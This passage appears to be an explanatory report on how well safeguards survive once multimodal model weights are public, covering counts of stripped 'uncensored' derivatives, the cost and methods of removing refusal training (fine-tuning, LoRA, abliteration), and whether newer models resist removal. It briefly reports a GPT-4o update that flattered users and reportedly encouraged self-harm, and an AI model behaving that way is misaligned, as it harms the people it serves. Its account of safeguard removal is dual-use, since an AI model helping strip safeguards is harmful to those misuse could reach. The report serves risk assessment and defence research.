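# How much deployment-side safety defences matter when multimodal model weights are public

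## What changes when a multimodal model's weights are public?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read scanned documents, answer questions about photographs and charts, and operate software from screenshots. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, first offered Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and built-in vision, as a hosted service (Kimi, 2026). It put the weights online on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The press often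 calls open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers keep the training data and training code to themselves.

Safeguards fall into two broad groups. Training-time safety covers every measure that shapes the weights before release. Deployment-side defences are safeguards applied by whoever runs the model, from content filters to account bans. In a hosted service, the developer usually controls both. Once the weights are public, other people can run the model, including some who want no safeguards at all. How much deployment-side defences still matter then depends partly on where in the system each safeguard sits.

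### How a vision-language model answers a request

A typical VLM joins an image encoder, a connector and a language decoder. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL family. Suppose someone photographs the label on a medicine bottle and types, "Can I take this with ibuprofen?" The encoder divides the photograph into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that records what the patch looks like. The connector, in Qwen3-VL a small two-layer network, merges each two-by-two block of these vectors into one vector of the same length as the decoder's word vectors. The typed question goes straight to the decoder, which converts it to vectors using its own table of word vectors.

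From here on the decoder handles both kinds of input alike. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors simply join the decoder's context like those of any other token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The decoder then writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far, as *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put the whole path into one line. For an image x, a question q and an answer a,

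p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)]), with Z = P(E(x)).

Here E is the encoder, P the connector and f the decoder; emb(q) is the question in vector form, and the square brackets join the two sequences end to end.

The parts of a multimodal model differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues used a 50-million-parameter connector to attach an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion. They trained only the connector. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic questions with pictures, the combined model scored 56.8%, compared with 42.3% without the pictures. Kimi K3's encoder has about 401 million parameters, according to *GroundAnything* (2026), or roughly 0.014% of the model.

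Almost all of a VLM's weights belong to its language model, the decoder, which composes the answer. A trained habit of refusing harmful requests must therefore lie largely in the decoder. Much of the research on open-weight safeguards used text-only models, and the shared decoder gives some reason to expect the findings to carry over to VLMs. That reason is not conclusive, because training can change the decoder. Qwen Team trained only the connector at first, but then adjusted all three parts together on some two trillion tokens, so the finished VLM's decoder differs from the original text model. Images also give harmful requests a second route to the decoder, because words printed in a photograph bypass any check that reads only typed text.

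### Where the safeguards sit

A developer's earliest chance to intervene is in the training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes filters that removed harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data for these two text-only models. Data filtering can also be much milder. Qwen Team screened web documents for "harmful or low-value categories", but its examples are advertisements, promotional content and clickbait.

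Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI used it on the gpt-oss models as well. Like data filtering, it affects the weights themselves.

The remaining safeguards operate once the model is in use. Inference-time defences act on a single request while the model is answering it. Some add a step to the answering process, such as placing a standing safety instruction before the user's message or inspecting the model's internal computations or written reasoning. Others filter inputs and outputs, often with a guard model, a separate model that classifies them as safe or unsafe. In account-level monitoring, the company running the service logs use over weeks, looks for patterns of abuse and bans offenders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such safeguards as widely used and often effective, though imperfect against attackers who set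 out to defeat them.

| Safeguard | Who controls it in a hosted service | Who controls it after download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | The developer | The developer's choices persist in the weights, but the new holder can train the model on what the developer left out |
| Refusal training | The developer | Whoever holds the copy, who can keep it, weaken it or remove it |
| Steps added during inference | The company running the service | Whoever runs the copy |
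| Input and output filters | The company running the service | Whoever runs the copy; a filter supplied with the weights is optional |
| Account-level monitoring | The company running the service | Nobody, unless the new operator offers a service with accounts of its own |

The person running a copy of the model need not be the person typing the request. A firm that builds a product on an open-weight VLM can surround it with filters that its customers cannot turn off. Such a firm is a cooperative deployer, a person or company that runs a model and wants its safeguards to work. OpenAI wrote its model card partly for deployers of this kind, and warned that some would need to add safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's hosted products. A model's size can also keep users from running it themselves. Kimi recommends running K3 on systems of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised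 chips that AI models run on, so most people who use that model presumably reach it through somebody else's server.

Where a safeguard sits does not determine how hard it is to remove, although the table could be read as showing that safeguards in the weights last and those around the weights do not. Some classifications encourage that reading. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* separates model-based safeguards, which cannot easily be detached from the model, from scaffolding-based ones, which accompany the model and which a user can trivially disable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) sorts safeguards by how much control each requires over the environment in which the model runs. Both are sound descriptions of location and control.

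Refusal training is the clearest example of a safeguard that is in the weights but can still be removed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, classes it among the techniques that are "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. Waterloo Engineering's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight language models they tested. By contrast, the filter on a hosted service is wholly outside the weights, and a user may find a way past it but cannot delete it. Filtering of training data, like refusal training, acts through the weights, but it appears to hold out longer, at least in text-only models. The two differ in tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights.

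### What a developer loses on publication

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe several difficulties that set open-weight models apart, four of which are losses of control. The most immediate is the loss of control over filters. Casper and colleagues think it is well worth developers supplying a filter with the weights, but the person running the model can turn it off.

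Stable Diffusion offers an early example. It is an image generator, which turns text into pictures and so is not a VLM, and Stability AI released it to the public in August 2022 with a safety filter attached. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the published code how the filter operated. The generator first finished its picture. CLIP, a separate model that represents images and captions in a common space, then turned the picture into a vector e. The filter compared e with 17 stored vectors, one for each sensitive concept, and blacked the picture out if for any concept i

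cos(e, cᵢ) > tᵢ,

where the cosine measures how nearly two vectors point the same way and tᵢ is the threshold for that concept. Three more stored vectors, all standing for depictions of children, lowered the thresholds when a picture came close to them.

All 17 of the filter's concepts were sexual. It let through violence and gore, yet blocked 8 of 15 attempts at a harmless picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The developers had published the vectors without the words behind them, to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered the words anyway, so withholding them did little to hinder misuse, but it kept cooperative deployers from knowing what the filter covered and what they needed to add. The filter also seems to have been an afterthought, since Stability AI gave researchers access to the model 12 days before the public launch but the filter appeared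 only three days before it. The filter was a separate check on finished pictures, so the generator worked just as well without it. Rando and colleagues argued that careful selection of the training images would probably have prevented more unsafe use than any output filter could.

Publishing the weights also lets people edit them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation, trains only a small set of added parameters. Abliteration edits the weights directly, without training, so that the model stops refusing requests. A model made from another in any of these ways, or by merging or compression, is called a derivative. Most derivatives have harmless purposes, such as better performance in a minority language or in medical note-taking. A stripped derivative is one whose maker deliberately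 removed the safeguards, often advertising the result as "uncensored". Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of these from text models alone.

Some companies also let customers edit hosted models by fine-tuning them, and several demonstrations of safeguard removal used these services. But the company can monitor the fine-tuning and withdraw the customer's access, and no one can do either once the weights have been downloaded. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough.

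Third, a developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model served through ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses; Casper and colleagues add that outside evaluation found it encouraging self-harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version. In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. If a comparable fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it and warned people, but existing copies would have kept working. Casper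 and colleagues do not allege such a fault; they compare only what a developer could do about one. Although gpt-oss-120b is text-only, the comparison applies equally to a VLM, because its weights are also files that are easy to copy.

OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to get around refusals, and that it could not then add mitigations or revoke access. It therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for misuse itself before release, to see how dangerous the result would be.

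In practice, public weights can be partly recalled. *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts removal from the large hosting platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and products built on the old version keep its flaws. A release that cannot be recalled is not necessarily dangerous. The danger depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Marginal risk can grow quickly, however, because open models are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on tests of cyberattack skills.

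The last of the four losses is oversight of use. A hosted service can check who its customers are, watch for misuse across many conversations and enforce its rules. None of this is possible when a model runs on a private machine, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tools to trace harmful models once they are in circulation. Many users have good reasons to value that privacy. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that no data return to the provider and that the provider cannot alter or retire a model others depend on. A hospital that wants to keep its patients' scans on its own computers, for example, needs a model that nobody else can monitor. The same privacy makes it hard for researchers to see how far open-weight models spread and what people do with them. Researchers can mostly count only what people choose to upload, including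 the stripped derivatives on public hosting platforms.

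## How often are safeguards removed from derivatives of open vision-language models?

People have uploaded thousands of stripped derivatives to Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing model weights, but these make up well under 1% of the models there. None of the main counts separates VLMs from text-only models, so the number of stripped VLMs is unknown. The counts do include some VLMs, and they show how fast the number of stripped models is growing and who distributes them.

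### The 10a Labs census

The fullest count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026). It covers repositories published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. A repository is a page that holds a model's files, and two repositories can hold the same model. 10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything published by 15 prolific accounts, which produced 17,727 candidates. It then used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to sort the candidates and remove false hits, which made up 30.3% of them.

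The 12,360 repositories that remained included 3,471 original stripped models, whose makers had removed the safeguards by abliteration, fine-tuning or a related method. Another 8,164 were quantised copies, which store each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The rest were 547 merges and 178 datasets for removing safeguards or training harmful behaviour. No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure how many repositories it missed or wrongly included, so the totals are best read as orders of magnitude.

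Uploaders published about 89 new originals a month up to October 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The jump coincided with the release of a free tool that automates abliteration, and the number of accounts making originals grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. 10a Labs attributes 54% of the new originals in early 2026 to this tool. The other 155 or so a month, which were made by other methods or whose makers did not mention the tool, are still well above the old rate. The tool's true share could be higher, since a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how they were made. Part of the rise may also be an artefact, because the census missed repositories deleted before the search, and older repositories had more time to be deleted.

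Of the accounts that published original models with safeguards removed, 61% published only one. Compressed copies of these models are much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of them and the largest making 36% of the total. That largest account runs a public system where anyone can request a conversion, which has about 3,000 discussions. Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but some makers' models are copied far more often. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people.

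### Why copying makes takedowns weak

If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies remain under other accounts and in other file formats. Some also remain on Ollama, a separate registry of models for personal computers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face were also available on five other platforms.

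The second-largest copier in the census has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs reports that other copies of those models remain elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. Acting against the few big copiers would still reach more files than acting against a thousand makers of originals. It is less clear that the effect would last, because much of the work is automated conversion that someone else could take over.

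The copying is not necessarily an attempt to evade takedowns. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, describe a growing number of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage popular open models in general. The third-largest copier in the 10a Labs census fits that description, since stripped models make up only 6% of its output. Companies also take part. One firm that sells access to AI models commissioned its own stripped model, and community accounts then published 73 repackaged versions of it.

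### Applications built on stripped models

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use a stripped model, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of these, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the safeguards being absent. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

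New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The increase began around mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared, so the surge in originals cannot have started it. Ease of installation is a better explanation. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of stripped models, which Ollama offers ready to install.

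An application's presence on GitHub shows that somebody wrote it, but gives little evidence of whether anyone runs it. The 92 projects for sexual role-play and stories, for example, averaged 3.7 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. GitHub also returns at most 1,000 results per query, so 10a Labs expects that its search missed many applications in languages other than English.

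### Whether stripped models really comply

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested whether modified models live up to labels such as "uncensored", which their makers choose. A search for 18 terms, with a cut-off of 9 September 2025, found 8,608 repositories under 1,303 accounts. Sokhansanj selected 20 modified models from these, added five unmodified ones for comparison, and gave each model the same 50 text requests. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its judgements of whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7% of the time.

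The modified models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. One unmodified model raised the latter average by complying with 39%; the other four complied with 18% or less. In the harmful instructions category, which includes requests such as help with a phishing message, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

Not all of the 50 requests were dangerous. Sokhansanj drew some of them from Chinese and European regulations, and one is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. The 80% therefore measures compliance with all the requests, not only dangerous ones. It also doesn't describe all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj chose large, recent models that looked modified rather than a random sample. Lin and colleagues nevertheless got a similar result with other models and prompts. The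 uncensored models in their test answered 69% of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 23% for the censored ones. Removing safeguards usually works, then, though the modified model may still refuse some requests.

Journalists have published more recent counts. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (31 May 2026) reports more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* for the newsletter Transformer, puts the number at more than 6,500 in July. Stokel-Walker also reports that in early October Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left up others by the same developer.

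Both figures are lower than the 12,360 that 10a Labs had counted by March, but that does not mean that stripped models became rarer. The journalists counted models with particular labels, whereas 10a Labs used dozens of terms and went through whole accounts. The difference of 500 between the two press figures does not measure two months' growth either, because NPR counted one label and Stokel-Walker counted three.

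### How many of them can read images

The studies differ in whether they include VLMs, and none reports results for them separately. Lin and colleagues collected only text-generation models, which probably excludes most VLMs because Hugging Face lists those under a separate heading, "image-text-to-text". Sokhansanj's introduction excludes multimodal models, but the method section includes any that answer in text, and one of the 20 tested models derives from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B. 10a Labs describes no filter by input type.

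In the 10a Labs census, four base model families account for nearly 80% of the repositories, and all four include models that accept images, which gives a rough idea of the overlap. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 12B as VLMs, and *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL with text-only models. Google lists Gemma 3 27B under image-text-to-text, and Hugging Face lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout the same way.

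| Family | Approximate share of the census | Examples that read only text | Examples that also accept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 30% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL |
| Llama (Meta) | 30% | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
| Gemma (Google) | 10% | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 12B and 27B |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | 9% | Mistral 7B | Mistral Small 3.1 |

We cannot calculate the number of stripped VLMs from these shares, because 10a Labs does not break the families down by version. Llama and Mistral probably contribute fewer VLMs than their shares in the table suggest, since their most popular small models read only text. Gemma may contribute more. Its share of Sokhansanj's repositories rose from 4.2% before March 2025 to 11.9% afterwards, and Gemma 3, whose larger sizes accept images, came out that month. Sokhansanj suggests instead that Gemma's share rose because Google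 offers it in sizes to suit different hardware.

A derivative of an image-capable model may not accept images itself. Someone who compresses a VLM can package only the decoder, which produces a text model. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* also extracts the decoders from VLMs, to test them on text. A derivative that has lost its safeguards but kept its image encoder would presumably also comply with harmful requests sent as images, because refusal depends largely on the decoder. Sokhansanj's study used only typed requests, so it cannot confirm this.

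### A share of what?

Several thousand stripped models may be a large or small share, depending on which total they are compared with. Hugging Face held more than 2 million model repositories when Sokhansanj searched it, and 3,273,389 on 26 November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Many of these have hardly any users. Longpre and colleagues had access to the platform's download records up to August 2025 and found that 851,000 models, each with at least 200 downloads, accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

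*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports 1,717 listed derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, a small text-only model from Meta: 845 fine-tunes, 617 adapters (add-on files of the kind LoRA produces), 25 merges and 230 compressed versions. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, also text-only, Han and Takahashi gathered 3,353 fine-tunes and adapters and used a language model to check the descriptions that contained relevant keywords. It classified 324 as documenting some safety-related aim or measure. The 324 include derivatives whose makers strengthened the safeguards as well as those whose makers removed them.

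| What is counted | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 8,608 repositories (Sokhansanj, September 2025) | More than 2 million model repositories | Under 0.43% |
| The same 8,608 | 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads (Longpre and colleagues) | 1% at most |
| 6,500 labelled models (Stokel-Walker, July 2026) | 3.27 million model repositories (ThreatRoundup, November 2026) | About 0.2% |
| 324 derivatives with a stated safety aim, in either direction (Han and Takahashi) | 3,353 fine-tunes and adapters of Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% |
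| 12 derivatives with a stated safety aim, in either direction (Han and Takahashi) | 132 fine-tunes and adapters of Qwen3.5-27B | 9.1% |
| 43.1 million downloads of stripped models (Sokhansanj) | 2.2 billion downloads (Longpre and colleagues) | About 2% |

The share of all repositories is the least useful of these measures because the total includes image classifiers, speech recognisers and other models that never refused requests. Some repositories contain no model at all. ThreatRoundup describes one account that opened 14 repositories in a day, 12 of them empty placeholders named after models that people were expecting.

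The share of a single model's derivatives comes closest to measuring how often safeguards are removed. Among makers who say what they did, this share appears to be less than one in ten for the two larger models in the table. It was lower still for Llama-3.2-1B, at 60 of 1,253 fine-tunes and adapters (4.8%). The shares would rise if they included makers who removed safeguards without saying so, and fall if they excluded those who added safeguards. Han and Takahashi do not say how many there were of either.

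The 2% of downloads is probably too high because Sokhansanj used the platform's public counter, which includes repeated downloads, while Longpre and colleagues counted each user at most once a day. By the public counter, all the stripped models in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads together, about as many as one official text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million.

The proportion of derivatives that are stripped matters to a company choosing one to build on, because it affects the chance of picking up a stripped model by mistake. It matters much less for judging misuse, because a person who wants a model without safeguards needs only one working copy. The useful figure there would be the share of capable open models that have at least one working stripped derivative. None of these studies reports it, but there are hints that it is high. In the 10a Labs census,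 one account covered 72 families of base models in 79 days. Stokel-Walker found that by November 2026, two of the stronger open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, both had versions on Hugging Face advertised as unrestricted or abliterated.

### Why none of this measures use

Download counts are an imprecise measure of how many people use a model. Sokhansanj points out that someone who rents a fresh cloud computer each day may download the same model each time, and each download adds to the count. Longpre and colleagues mention a popular program for running models that downloads one small, outdated model whenever its automatic tests run. Counts can also understate use, since a single download can supply a service with thousands of customers. Hugging Face gave no download figures for 837 of the repositories in Sokhansanj's study.

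Hosted services, where the provider can monitor use, rarely offer models with their safeguards removed. Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and found one uncensored model among 529. Most use of these models therefore probably takes place on people's own or rented machines, where it is hard to observe. However, Lin and colleagues identified 52 public web applications that ran on uncensored models. One application reportedly had more than 14,000 active users.

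Download figures can also mislead about which models matter. Sokhansanj found that quantised (compressed) versions made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, which would make the compressed copies in the 10a Labs census less important than their numbers suggest. But in the same study, one account received 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs lists that account as the largest publisher of compressed copies. The two download figures can hardly both be right. The 10.1% is more likely to be wrong, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and warns that they are unreliable.

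### What keyword searches miss and what they overcount

All the counts so far began with keyword searches, which can miss models whose makers don't use the expected words. Lin and colleagues describe a model whose page did not say whether it had safeguards, but whose listed training data revealed that it did not. They therefore built a network linking models and datasets to those they were made from, and trained a classifier on it. In a comparison using 1,218 uncensored and 1,218 censored models, keyword matching classified 74% correctly and the network method 99%.

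Keyword searches would probably do worse at finding unlabelled models in practice than they did in that test, because most of the test's uncensored models came from a pool whose makers had tagged them "uncensored". The network method has a related weakness, because Lin and colleagues used keyword searches to collect nearly all of the 17,104 models they sorted. The 11,598 stripped models they identified therefore exclude any that no search returned.

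Overcounting has several causes. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", which harmless models can also match. Compressed copies inflate any count of repositories. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, whether or not somebody had removed them, so their list includes Mistral 7B and other models released with little or no refusal training. Seven of the ten most downloaded entries are official releases of this sort, and they account for about 40% of the list's roughly 179 million downloads. This is a large part of why that total is four times Sokhansanj's.

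A correct label can also exaggerate how much safety a derivative has lost. Han and Takahashi tested a derivative of Llama-3.2-1B whose maker had removed its refusals by editing the weights. It scored only 1.9 points below the official model on their combined safety tests, while another derivative, trained on a content-safety dataset, scored 14.2 points below. They ran every model with a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, which may have hidden some of the damage, but ranking these two models by their descriptions would still have put them in the wrong order.

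## How easily are safeguards lost, on purpose or by accident?

With one rented chip, anyone can now get an open-weight model of moderate size to stop refusing harmful requests within an hour or two. Fine-tuning for ordinary purposes can also weaken a model's safeguards, but the damage varies widely by model and dataset. Most of the evidence on both deliberate and accidental loss comes from text-only models.

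### What removal cost in 2023 and what it costs now

Cost has not been much of an obstacle to removing safeguards since at least 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the refusal training of a text-only model with 70 billion parameters, using one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. They spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. Their models then refused about 1% of unsafe instructions, down from 100%, according to a summary by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that another team undid safety training with roughly a hundred examples. The work did require expertise to prepare the examples, run the training and check that the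 model still functioned.

Removing safety training soon became faster. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports doing it to Llama 3, also text-only, in minutes on a single GPU. Abliteration then made training unnecessary. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that abliteration took less computation than fine-tuning and worsened the model's answers to harmless open-ended questions less. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) timed automated searches for a suitable edit to models with 22 to 32 billion parameters. On one data-centre GPU, the median search took 18 minutes with one class of methods and 81 minutes with another.

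The skill needed to remove safeguards has changed most. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. NPR adds that an automated tool can finish in as little as a few minutes. A cheap laptop can hold only a small model, so Schwartz and Young are describing opposite ends of the range. For the largest models, the cost is higher than it was in 2023 but still small. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3.

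The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Lack of skill is less of a barrier than it was, partly because of the automated tools and partly because thousands of stripped models are already online, so most people who want one need only download it. Stripped versions of new models may also appear quickly. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which accepts images and video, on 14 August 2026, and another team had removed its refusals two days later, according to EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026).

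### Why refusal comes off so easily

Refusal training changes how a model responds to harmful requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A model that refuses to explain how a poison works usually retains what it learned about poisons, so someone who removes the refusal does not have to supply that information.

Research on models' internals supports this picture. A model represents a request as long lists of numbers called activations. Young summarises experiments on 13 chat models in which one pattern in these numbers, called a direction, largely controlled refusal. Adding this pattern made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them answer harmful ones. Researchers still disagree about whether one direction is enough to describe refusal in every model. Some of the work Young reviews also suggests that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately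 from the decision to refuse it. If so, a model stripped of its safeguards may still represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway. Another study in the review estimated that only about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety.

Before publishing its text-only gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested whether further training could remove their safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this training brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0%, while the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Losing refusals matters more when a model is more capable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares the dangerous capabilities of models with and without their safeguards, and in text-only Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models the difference grew with model size.

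A VLM's decoder writes its answers, including any refusal, so a change to the decoder alone can affect answers about images. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) provides direct evidence from three VLMs: Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and Phi-3-Vision. Suppressing the refusal signal inside the models made them abstain much less often, and their new answers generally matched the picture, so the information about the image must already have been available when they abstained. Amplifying the signal made them abstain more often on the same pictures.

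These tests used VQA-v2, a collection of questions about everyday photographs, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about dangerous requests. They still make it likely that a derivative with an edited decoder and an untouched encoder will answer harmful questions about images.

### Whether newer models resist better

Model developers could in principle be making refusal harder to remove with each release. A recent removal method's creator has made this claim, reporting that direction-based abliteration often fails on the latest models while their own optimisation-based method still works. Direction-based methods look for the refusal pattern described above, whereas optimisation-based methods search more broadly for changes that make the model comply, without assuming that such a pattern exists.

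In November 2026 Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. Young used the same search budget to find edits for every model, then tested the edited versions on 972 harmful text prompts. These prompts came from different sets than the ones used to choose the edits, although 44 overlapped with prompts in those sets. Young used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to identify refusals. In the table, a positive change means the newer model kept more of its refusals than the older one.

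| Older and newer release | Change with direction-based methods (points) | Change with the optimisation-based method (points) | Newer model's refusals before editing | Newer model's lowest refusals after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +10.7 | +34.4 | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +4.7 | −26.0 | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +36.9 | −2.5 | 84.1% | 10.8% |
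| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +17.3 | +14.2 | 88.5% | 18.0% |

The changes range from −1 to +37 percentage points for the direction-based methods and from −26 to +34 for the other method, with no consistent trend towards resistance. The newer Qwen models already refused 13 to 16 points more than their predecessors before anyone edited them, which explains part of the increase in the two Qwen pairs.

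A person who wants a stripped model can try several methods and keep the best result, so the last column matters most for misuse. Every newer model's refusal rate fell to 18% or less under at least one method. Testing a single method can be misleading. One direction-based edit left Gemma-4-31B refusing as often as before, while the optimisation-based method removed nearly all its refusals. Even the figures in the last column are too high for some models. Among derivatives that other people had published, Young found one of Qwen3.8-27B that refused only 1.4% of the prompts and one of Olmo-3.1-32B that refused 0.7%.

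By the same measure, the newer model resisted the removal of its safeguards somewhat better in three of the five pairs in this experiment. The lowest refusal rate for the older Qwen, OLMo and small Qwen models was between 3.6% and 4.7%, compared with 10.8% to 18.0% for their successors. At those rates, the newer models still answered more than four fifths of the requests without refusing. Young's study does not test defences that researchers have designed to withstand removal.

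### How far to trust the numbers

Young ran the search only once for each method on the eight larger models. When Young repeated it on the small Qwen pair, changing little more than the random choices, the share of refusals moved by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. One result in the table disappeared: with the optimisation-based method, the newer small model kept 14.2 points more refusals than the older one in the first run, but had no such advantage in the second. If the larger models vary as much, many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Only the direction-based increase for OLMo stood out under both statistical models Young used for this variation.

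The choice of prompts mattered too. Young wrote or collected 200 prompts about malicious code and took the other 772 from public test sets. Gemma's average increase with direction-based methods came entirely from the code prompts. The newer Gemma kept 49.3 points more refusals than the older one on those prompts, but 6.8 points fewer on the public ones.

No person checked the decisions of WildGuard, the automatic judge, on the edited models, whose answers may differ from those in its training data. WildGuard's developer also made the OLMo models and used some of the same data for both, which could bias its judgements of OLMo's answers. However, a second automatic judge gave a similar increase for OLMo, of 32.3 points instead of 36.9. Counting stock refusal phrases, a simpler method, agreed reasonably well with WildGuard on the original models but much less well on the edited ones, partly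 because edited models often comply at length and then add a disclaimer, which is counted as a refusal.

An answer that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. When WildGuard did not class an answer from Young's larger edited models as a refusal, another classifier judged it harmful 75.1% of the time. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Its refusal and safety measures disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses to harmful prompts, about 11%. In 92% of those disagreements, the response contained no explicit refusal but the safety classifier rated it safe. Such an answer might be vague, evasive or irrelevant. The fall in refusals is therefore an upper limit on the increase in harmful help, and the true increase may be much smaller.

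### What removal costs in capability

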